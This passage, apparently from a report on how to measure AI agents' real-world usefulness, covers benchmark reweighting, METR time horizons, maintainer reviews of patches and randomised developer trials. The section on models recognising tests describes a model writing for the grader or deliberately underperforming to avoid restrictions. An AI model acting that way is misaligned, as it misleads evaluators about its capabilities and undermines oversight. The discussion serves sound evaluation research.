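Weights also cannot correct for differences within a stratum. If the multi-file changes in the test touch three files and those in deployment touch thirty, the 60% success rate will not hold in deployment. The company can check for such differences by comparing the size and age of test and deployment tickets within each stratum, and can split any stratum that is too mixed.

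Now suppose the three kinds of change make up only 90% of the work, in the same proportions as before. The other 10% is database migrations, which the test doesn't include. The tested kinds contribute 0.9 × 46%, or about 41 points. The migrations could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the company can state only a range of 41% to 51%, before sampling error. With sampling error, the range is roughly 33% to 60%.

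### Doubly robust estimation

Three strata may not capture everything that makes a ticket hard, and the company may have more patches than its engineers can grade. Suppose the agent has also produced patches for 2,000 recent tickets, which nobody has merged or reviewed, while engineers have graded the 200 from the test. *Doubly robust estimation* combines the two sets. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapt it to the evaluation of language models. Applied to the patches, their method uses two statistical models:

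- An outcome model predicts the grade an engineer would give. It learns from the graded patches, using features of the ticket and the patch together with a rating from another AI model.
- A reweighting model estimates how much more common each kind of ticket is in deployment than among the graded ones. It also corrects for missing grades. If engineers give up on half the patches of some kind, each grade they do finish counts double.

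The estimate is

(average of μ̂ over the deployment tickets) + (average of α̂ · (y − μ̂) over the test tickets)

Here μ̂ is the predicted grade, y is the engineer's grade (1 for an acceptable patch, 0 otherwise) and α̂ is the weight, which is zero for a patch that nobody graded. The first part is the prediction for deployment. The second part corrects it using the prediction errors on graded patches.

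The three strata show why the estimate is still correct when only one of the two models is wrong. Suppose the weights are right, but the outcome model predicts 50% for changes that need undocumented context, when the truth is 20%. Its predictions for the other changes are right. The first part of the estimate is then 61%. Changes that need undocumented context make up a tenth of the test and have a weight of 5, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × (20 − 50) = −15 points, and the result is 46%. If the outcome model is right, its errors on graded patches average out to zero within each stratum, so the correction is zero and the result is 46% whatever the weights.

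If both models are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. With a prediction of 50% and a weight of 2.5, the correction is only −7.5 points and the result is 53.5%. Halving both models' errors, which gives a prediction of 35% and a weight of 3.75, cuts the estimate's error from 7.5 points to less than 2, because that error depends on the product of the two models' errors. Guerdan and colleagues therefore require in their general proof that this product shrink fast enough as the sample grows, so faster improvement in one model can offset slower improvement in the other.

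Their own experiments concern people's ratings of chatbot replies. The additional AI ratings come from a model instructed to rate as a person of a given age, education or other background would. Guerdan and colleagues call these *persona ratings* and treat them as informative but imperfect. They made the test sample differ from the target population, let some raters drop out, and counted how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average:

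| Method | Fully synthetic data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Doubly robust, weights calculated from two separate estimates | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| RePPI, the best earlier method | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Plain average of the ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |

RePPI combines human and AI ratings but assumes that the test sample and the target come from the same distribution. The interval around the plain average almost never contained the true value, because a larger sample of the wrong mix only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

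These results are encouraging, though the data is partly artificial. PRISM consists of real conversations, but GPT-5 supplied the ratings in place of human ones. DICES has real human ratings of 300 conversations, and there the best method missed the truth 14% of the time instead of 5%. The gap between that method's two versions on DICES also shows that the result can depend heavily on how one estimates the weights, which is difficult for text. None of these experiments involved grading a long piece of work such as a software patch.

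Like importance weighting, the method assumes no concept shift. It also can't make up for the missing migrations, because the outcome model would have to predict the agent's performance on them without any graded migrations to correct its predictions.

### Four workplace benchmarks

Few buyers can build all of this themselves, so many will start from a public benchmark of professional work. Four prominent ones differ in design.

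OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version that gives models the GDPval tasks along with a command line and web access (*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*). The company also introduced its own benchmark, built around four projects that each last several weeks (*Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026). For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Sun, Han and colleagues worked with more than 250 industry experts on over a thousand tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel published the newest of these benchmarks, *GDPx* (2026), in November for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

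| Benchmark | Choice of tasks | Context supplied | Grading | Best score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 220 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries | Mostly in the prompt | AI judges compare two models' work | Claude Opus 5.5, Elo 1866 |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks by experts in data science, product management and strategy | Nearly 2,000 files in all, often contradictory | AI judges apply a checklist and compare models' work | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Elo 1811 |
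| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 public tasks from 55 fields, based on the US occupational classification | A working computer environment for each task | Programs compare the result with a hidden reference | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9% passed |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields chosen for their expected value to AI companies | Simulated workplaces, some with thousands of files | Share of tasks passed, fields weighted equally | Claude Opus 5.5, 12% |

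Test tasks vary most in how much context they supply. In one GDPval task, the model has to produce a stage plan for a touring band, and the prompt lists every musician's microphones, monitors and instruments. A real technician would have had to find out much of this. In AA-Briefcase, the facts are scattered across more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Artificial Analysis worked out how many files a model needs for each checklist item. The stronger models passed about 55% of the items that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Items that need many files may also be harder in other ways, but the drop suggests that a test with all the facts in the prompt will overstate success on jobs where finding them is part of the work.

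Even AA-Briefcase leaves out some conditions found in deployment. The agent can't ask anyone a question or use the internet. Each task is a separate run, so the agent's mistakes from one week don't carry over to later weeks. At most, it receives standard files in place of its own earlier work.

How a test is graded determines what a buyer can do with the score. An Elo rating, as in chess, comes from head-to-head comparisons. If GDPval-AA's ratings follow the usual chess formula, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with a model at the reference level of 1600. The rating doesn't measure whether either model's work is good enough to use. A buyer also can't use it in the calculation that gave 46%, which needs a success rate for each stratum. The share of tasks in which a model meets every item on a checklist is closer to what an employer needs to know. When AA-Briefcase came out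 in June, that share was only 3% for the leading model. People also disagree about quality. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, an article for company founders, reports that human experts comparing GDPval work agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Programs that check answers against a hidden reference avoid such disagreements, but they only work for tasks with a definite result. AI judges can grade a memo or a presentation, but those that apply AA-Briefcase's checklist don't see the source files. They are instructed to accept a citation that is present, specific and well formed, so they could miss an invented source that a careful manager would catch.

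Scores can also differ widely between parts of a single benchmark. Sun, Han and colleagues report that models on average pass fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, which is consistent with the best system's 45.9% on the public set. The public set covers fields unevenly, with 19 tasks in business and finance and 19 in computing and mathematics but only two in law, so a score reweighted for a law firm would be based on two tasks. One task, diagnosing a failure in a payment system, closely resembles the payments company's work, but one result is not enough to estimate a success rate. Snorkel AI says that, to limit leaks, the organisers replace some of the public tasks about every six months and use private ones for the official ranking.

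### Why GDPx leaves out whole sectors

GDPx covers chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment and the use of AI to improve AI. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel believe that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where the most advanced models earn a high return, not from the whole economy. They therefore think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from a list of occupations when tracking the progress of frontier models.

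That is a reasonable choice for tracking the frontier, but it depends on a revenue forecast, and the score can't be used to check whether that forecast is wrong. If agents turned out to be very useful to insurers, the GDPx score would not reflect it. An insurer has the same problem as the payments company with its untested migrations, except that none of the insurer's work is tested. Even a firm in one of the 11 covered sectors needs the result for its own sector, since no firm divides its work equally among them all.

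Kan, Megalaa and Patel wanted tasks that current models rarely solve, so the best score of 12% partly reflects how they selected them. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, but with an average of about 19 tasks per field, a model that can solve around 15% of similar tasks could still score zero. According to Tamindir's Turkish report on the benchmark, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the tasks come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These firms know how to make hard, realistic tasks, but they may also have sold similar ones to developers, which would make the test closer to some models' training data than it appears.

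Safety classifiers, the filters that stop a model from answering certain requests, lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo* reports that GPT-6 Astra takes first place when those three fields are excluded. Someone who wants to know what the underlying model can do should leave the blocked answers out of the score. A security firm that will use the product should count them as failures, because its staff will run into the same filters.

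### When a better model changes the work

A deployment mix describes how people use the agents they have now. When a better agent arrives, they give it different work. Suppose a new agent succeeds on 95% of small fixes, 70% of multi-file changes and 30% of changes that need undocumented context, beating the old agent on all three. On the old mix of 20/30/50, it would score 55%. But the first results impress the engineers, who start giving it harder tickets, and the mix becomes 10/20/70. Its overall success rate is then 44.5%, slightly below the 46% the old agent scored on the old mix.

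A manager who saw only the totals might conclude that the upgrade had failed. The company should therefore report results by stratum and give the date of the task mix it used. It can then update each stratum's share every month or so and recalculate the score without running the agent again. New kinds of work require new tests. If engineers start using the agent to plan a move to another database system, for example, reweighting results from past maintenance tickets will not show how well it does.

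Using the agent can also change what a stratum contains. Once engineers notice that the agent fails because it lacks context, they may start writing that context down, and some tickets will then become ordinary multi-file changes. Mukundan and colleagues therefore call for monitoring both the environment and the decisions people make with the system. Forecasting the mix before release is much harder, so the company might do better to calculate the score for several plausible mixes than to rely on one.

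### When a model recognises a test

A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, and may then act differently than it would in deployment. Invented company names, unusually tidy folders or a scoring script left among the files could reveal the test. The instructions can also reveal it directly, as in AA-Briefcase, where they tell the agent that it is working in a "multi-week simulated workplace scenario".

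A model that recognises a test might take more care than usual, or write for the grader instead of the user, and so score too high. It might also hold back and score too low, for example if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions on its use. In both cases the test measures a propensity along with the capability.

Making a test more like deployment often makes it harder to recognise as a test. The payments company can use real, unedited tickets, give the model the deployed agent's instructions, and mix test tickets into the ordinary queue. It can also run the same tickets twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. A clear difference in success rate would be good evidence that the signs affect performance. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that recognition has no effect, since the model may have recognised the test both times. A model probably has little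 reason to underperform deliberately on routine maintenance, so a mix of tickets that doesn't match deployment is likely to be a larger source of error for this company. Recognition could matter much more in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score can delay a model's release.

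## Checking test scores against real work

The payments company's reweighted test put the agent's success rate at 46%. If engineers then accept only 30% of the agent's patches during a month of work on real tickets, the forecast was too high. *Predictive validity* is how well test results forecast results in later use, and evaluators measure it by comparing a recorded forecast with what happened. A test can rank several models correctly and still overstate every model's success rate, so the ranking and the success rates both need checking.

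Four designs are commonly used to check test scores against real work. The weakest is to have experts review outputs that already passed the test. This shows whether the test's standard matches the one people apply at work, but the tasks are still test tasks. The second is trial use alongside human work, where an AI agent and engineers attempt the same new tickets, and the engineers grade the agent's patches without merging them. These tasks are real, but nobody relies on the agent yet. The third, observational data, shows what happens once people do rely on it, but those who adopt a tool may differ from those who don't, and other things change over the same period. The fourth, a randomised trial, avoids both problems by randomly assigning who may use AI, or on which tasks.

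### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure that relates test scores to human work. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it and calculated it as follows:

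1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The longest take many hours.
2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they used researchers' estimates.
3. They ran each model about eight times on each task.
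4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates success to task length.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 results, the length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, β is about 0.86. The curve then predicts 94% success on four-minute tasks and 20% on tasks of 500 minutes.

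Length is only part of what makes a task hard. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Across all the models since 2019, the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months.

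### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Programs score all of these tasks. The agent never has to work with other agents, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. To find out how much these features matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks that take a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors, giving one point for each factor present.

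| Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It is a real problem or represents a whole real task, not a simplified part of one |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as guesses |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional could well make an early mistake that permanently lowers the score |
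| Changing environment | The situation changes even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | The agent can't easily separate its own effects from other events |
| Scoring not fully automatic | A person has to judge at least part of the result |
| Unstated purpose | A result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unstated criteria | Missing information about the scoring makes the best course of action uncertain |
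| Opponents | Another agent or program exploits weak play |
| No means of checking | The task gives the agent no ready way to check its answer |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to work with others, or run several processes, in real time |
| Self-modification | The agent has to change part of itself or build itself a tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to become permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
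| Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |

The payments company's ticket asks for a database field to be renamed, and a partner bank's nightly import depends on that field. The ticket would score at least six points because it is real work, an engineer judges the patch, and a patch can do what the ticket asks and still be useless. The ticket also doesn't mention the import, no test covers it, and the agent has to find out about it. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

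Each extra messiness point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone predicted, so the model's chance of success on the renaming ticket would be roughly 23 percentage points lower than on an equally long METR task of average messiness. This estimate is rough, because messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation and the researchers had picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. Only the last factor comes close to measuring distance from the training data, and it depends on what the raters considered unusual.

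Messier tasks were harder, but models improved on them just as fast as on cleaner ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the tasks.

A messier task can be harder for people but easier for a model. In one task, the solver had to find a fact in a collection of files. When METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and reworded the question to match, people needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report" from the question, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

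### Two further checks in the 2025 paper

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The time horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that errors in the benchmark's time estimates explain the faster growth. Four tasks that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easiest tasks take longer than estimated, the weaker models' horizons are underestimated and growth looks too fast.

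In the other check, a small trial alongside human work, METR gave three models five recent issues from one of its own code repositories. It also gave some of the issues to contractors, and the repository's maintainers graded every solution. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers had. The models' success rates roughly matched what the horizon curve predicts from the contractors' times, but were lower than it predicts from the maintainers' times. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. No model completed it in about 30 runs.

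The horizon therefore matches the work of a skilled newcomer more closely than that of someone who knows the code. If the same ratios held at the payments company, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to 27 to 96 minutes of its own engineers' time. There are too few issues here to establish the ratio, but a company can measure its own by timing a new contractor and an experienced engineer on the same tickets.

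### What the horizon can't support

In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors published a note through METR about common misreadings of the horizon. It measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, because models usually finish a task much faster than people do. It is also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons can also vary greatly between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

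According to the same note, developers can train on anything a program can grade, so an automatically graded test will tend to overstate real performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. (The rule of three gives the same number.) The author still stands by the long-run growth rate, which depends much less on any one model's exact horizon.

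Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the growth rate as well. He argues that the headline result should come from the messiest half of the tasks, because they are closest to real software work. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of that half. He also objects that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task. He says that paying these people by the hour rewarded slowness, despite the bonuses for speed. Most of the longer tasks came from one collection, and about a third of the tasks in that collection had public solutions.

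METR did not comment on the article before publication, but it has addressed parts of the argument elsewhere. On its tracker, it acknowledges that the tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that the human times are probably longer than an expert who knows the project would need. It defends the trend by arguing that models improved equally fast on messier tasks, and that even a tenfold error in every horizon would delay a forecast by only a few years.

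Witkin replies that the error may depend on task length, since experts might be much faster than measured on long tasks but not on short ones. Measured task length rises from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. If long tasks really take a tenth of the measured time and the times for short tasks are right, the factor is 330, or 8.4 doublings. By this rough calculation, the doubling time would be nearly ten months instead of seven, which is a large correction but still means rapid exponential growth.

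The 30% figure also has problems as a headline result. Messier tasks tend to be longer, so the figure reflects both messiness and length, and it covers no model released since mid-2025. Even the messier half of the tasks is tidier than much real work. A forecaster interested in the rate of progress can reasonably use the whole set, but the payments company needs to know how well models perform on tasks like its own, and neither number shows that.

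METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the time horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model solves almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the tracker can show that its horizon is long but can't give a reliable figure.

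### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches written by five models. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and together they covered 95 of its 500 issues. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch as it stood and, if not, gave their main reason. They were not told whether a person or a model had written it.

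Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted counts as reaching 50% of the human level. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 without the adjustment.

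METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty that the adjustment adds. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches and has a margin of about 13 points, so a model at 34% could be between 42% and 62% of the human level.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, or fixed it but introduced new bugs. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the additional passing patches failed on code quality, so the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. The tests therefore accepted patches that the projects would have turned down, while OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found tests that reject correct patches.

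The choice of grader also changes the time horizon. On these issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

METR's study shows that a benchmark score of 60% did not mean that maintainers could merge 60% of a model's patches. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the study (September 2025), may also do better.

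### Randomised trials with developers

METR has also measured whether AI saves developers time. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve around half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so few people would have forecast a slowdown from the benchmark.

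A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR regards these figures as very weak evidence because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

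Holding tasks back can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take two, so AI saves 45% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates and is redesigning the study.

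Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew that developers had misjudged such gains before, reported the smallest increases in value of any group.

### Activity and finished software

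Observational studies can cover far more people. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer. Their data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the number of merges per developer was 2.09 times what it had been before the mandate.

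The rise is impressive, but the company had made this number a target, and engineers can reach such a target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. A single company's history also isn't enough to separate the effect of the tools from that of the mandate. Nor does the number show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect from lines of code to finished releases. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. For developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work independently, the estimated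 combined effects were:

| Measure | Compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps mostly increased, but their total use in the first three months did not. Developers who adopt a tool may still differ from the developers they were matched with in ways the data doesn't show, and the study covers little of the internal software that firms like the payments company write. But a bias that affected all the measures equally could not explain why the effect shrinks at each stage.

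### Why output depends on more than the tested capability

A coding benchmark measures one step in producing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, combine it with other people's work and release it. In work published in July 2026, METR (2026) gives a formula for the gain in a researcher's total output when AI speeds up only the coding:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

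Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Suppose coding took half the time and becomes ten times as fast. If code can't replace other work at all (σ = 0), output rises 1.8-fold. With σ = 0.25 it doubles, and with σ = 2 it rises 5.5-fold. METR doesn't know the right value for AI research, so it tries a range. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for a similar quantity in their own model of software production. With that value in METR's formula, even infinitely fast coding would raise output only 2.5-fold in this example.

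Reviewing the agent's work also takes time, whether or not the work is correct. METR's maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes grading each solution to the internal issues. At that rate, if an engineer could do a task in five minutes and has to redo it whenever the agent fails, the agent saves time only if it succeeds in more than 70% of attempts. For a five-hour task, a 2% success rate would be enough if review still took 3.5 minutes, though a larger patch would take longer to review.

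The same capability can therefore produce very different gains in two companies. A model's score could also rise without any increase in output if reviewers were already the bottleneck. Output, whether disappointing or doubled, is therefore weak evidence of whether a test measured capability correctly. To check the test, the payments company should compare its forecast with the share of patches that engineers accept, and measure time saved and releases separately.

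### Running a trial and reading the logs

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, psychology and economics to trials of AI use, with 33 guidelines under five principles. The outcome should measure what the researchers care about rather than a convenient substitute. The difference between groups should come from access to AI. The researchers should state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems the result covers. The statistics should support the conclusion, and others should be able to check the work.

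Several of the dangers are specific to AI. People in the control group may use a chatbot anyway or learn tricks from colleagues who have access, and the developer may update the model during the study. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, monitoring which tools people use, and assigning whole teams instead of individuals to each group where people influence each other. For new causal claims, they set a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

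The stricter threshold requires more tickets. Suppose the payments company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving in time per ticket, and the logarithm of ticket times has a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible for such varied work. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it needs about 315 tickets with AI and 315 without. At 0.005, it needs about 535 of each. Assigning whole teams rather than individual tickets would raise both numbers.

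Trials and tests show whether an agent succeeded, but not how. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend examining the full record of what the agent received, did and produced. An evaluator should first decide what the analysis is for: checking whether the score reflects capability, whether the capability will carry over to deployment, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. If the aim is to find rare disasters, such as a deleted database, the search should flag too much rather than too little, since people can quickly dismiss false alarms.

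One of their examples would matter a great deal to the payments company. Logs of customer-service agents showed that some had refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A pass-or-fail test scores these runs zero, the same as runs in which the agent gave up, so two agents with equal scores could cost a company very different amounts.

Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles simulated airline customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate, by nearly 50%, how often frontier agents succeed in all five attempts at a task.

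### Monitoring after release

A forecast that was accurate in the first month can fail later because the work has changed. The payments company can watch for this with measurements that it mostly collects anyway:

| Measurement | Sign that use has left the tested range |
|---|---|
| Share of tickets in each stratum | A growing share fits none of the tested strata |
| Files changed and agent actions per ticket | Typical values exceed those of most test tasks |
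| A classifier that separates new tickets from test tickets | It becomes more accurate from month to month |
| Acceptance rate in each stratum | It falls outside the margin around the forecast |
| Patches that engineers later undo | They increase although acceptance stays the same |
| Model version, tools and instructions | Any of them differs from the tested set-up |

The larger the share of work the test left out, the less certain the overall success rate. If database migrations, which the test left out, grow from 10% to 25% of the work, the range of possible rates widens from 10 to 25 percentage points before sampling error, even if the agent does as well as ever on everything else.

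The first three measurements need no grading, so the company can run them on every ticket. But they can't detect concept shift, which shows up only in the outcomes. For example, if the company changes its rule for missing records, the tickets will look the same but the agent's usual patch will be wrong.

Outcomes take longer to interpret. The forecast from the test was 60% success on multi-file changes, based on 60 tasks. Suppose engineers accept 38 of 80 such patches in one month, or 47.5%. The shortfall of 12.5 points is within the margin of error for the difference between the two rates, which is about 16 points because both are samples. More months of data would reduce that margin only to about 12 points, because the test had only 60 tasks. For an earlier warning, the company can compare each month with the months before it, which soon provide a larger sample than the test did.

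A high acceptance rate can also overstate the agent's ability. Engineers who have come to trust the agent may review its patches less carefully or stop giving it the kinds of ticket it fails on, much as the developers in METR's study held tasks back. Each month, the company could have a second engineer review a random sample of accepted patches without seeing the first decision. It could also run the agent on a few randomly chosen tickets that engineers kept for themselves.

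## How to state a claim that a capability will generalise

The payments company has a test result and a way to check it against real work, but it still has to state its conclusion. If it writes "the agent can maintain our software", nobody can say how many rejected patches would disprove the claim.

### Several descriptions fit the same scores

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying difficulty in 1955. Suppose every emerald examined before some date *t* is green. Call a thing *grue* if it is examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is then both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two claims differ about emeralds first examined after *t*, so examining more emeralds before *t* cannot show which is right.

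*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the riddle to AI tests. Suppose a model scores well on legal questions that come with all the texts needed to answer them. The score fits the descriptions "good at legal reasoning", "good at answering legal questions from supplied texts" and "good at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions imply the same results on every test item, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding and citing the current law. A thousand more questions in the same format would make the score more precise without showing which description is right.

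Goodman recommended terms that have worked in past predictions, such as "green", over terms that have not, such as "grue". That helps less with AI models, because the past predictions that used "legal reasoning" successfully were about people. Reynolds asks, more modestly, that authors write down the rule they use to extend a result to unobserved cases. Other people can then check the inference, though it can still be wrong.

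### The projectibility audit

Reynolds calls an inference from observed to unobserved cases *projectible* if the evidence justifies it. The term applies to a single inference, so a benchmark can't be projectible in general.

Most arguments from a benchmark to a real use contain several such inferences. For example, someone might argue that a model scores well on legal questions, that a product built on it will therefore draft good memos, and that lawyers will catch the remaining errors. A *projectibility audit* checks an argument like this as follows:

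1. Split the argument into links, each running from a source (what someone observed) to a target (what they conclude).
2. Describe every source and target in five fields: object, population, conditions, outcome and period.
3. At each join, compare the target of one link with the source of the next. Any difference needs its own evidence.
4. Where the fields match, check that the assumptions behind the two links are compatible, that the same data does not count twice, and that the uncertainty in one link carries over to the next.
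5. Mark each link as supported, defeated or unresolved.

The fields often show that two things with the same name have little in common:

| Field | "Legal tasks" in the benchmark | "Legal tasks" at a law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with a search index, prompts and a lawyer's review |
| Population | New questions from the same templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's records |
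| Conditions | The test's prompt, settings and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Two links in an argument can each be well supported and still not connect. Suppose a model answers 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a product's drafts. Neither result covers memos that leave out an important case. If 20% of the drafts do so and the lawyers don't check for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will be defective even though both results are true. Comparing the fields of the two links would expose this gap, because their outcomes differ.

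A chain can also fail when all the fields match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether a draft is defective and Z whether the final memo is. The probability of a defective final memo at a given score is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible draft outcomes d. A study of lawyers' reviews usually gives only P(Z | D), averaged over all systems. Using that average is safe if the score carries no further information about the review's success once the draft outcome is known.

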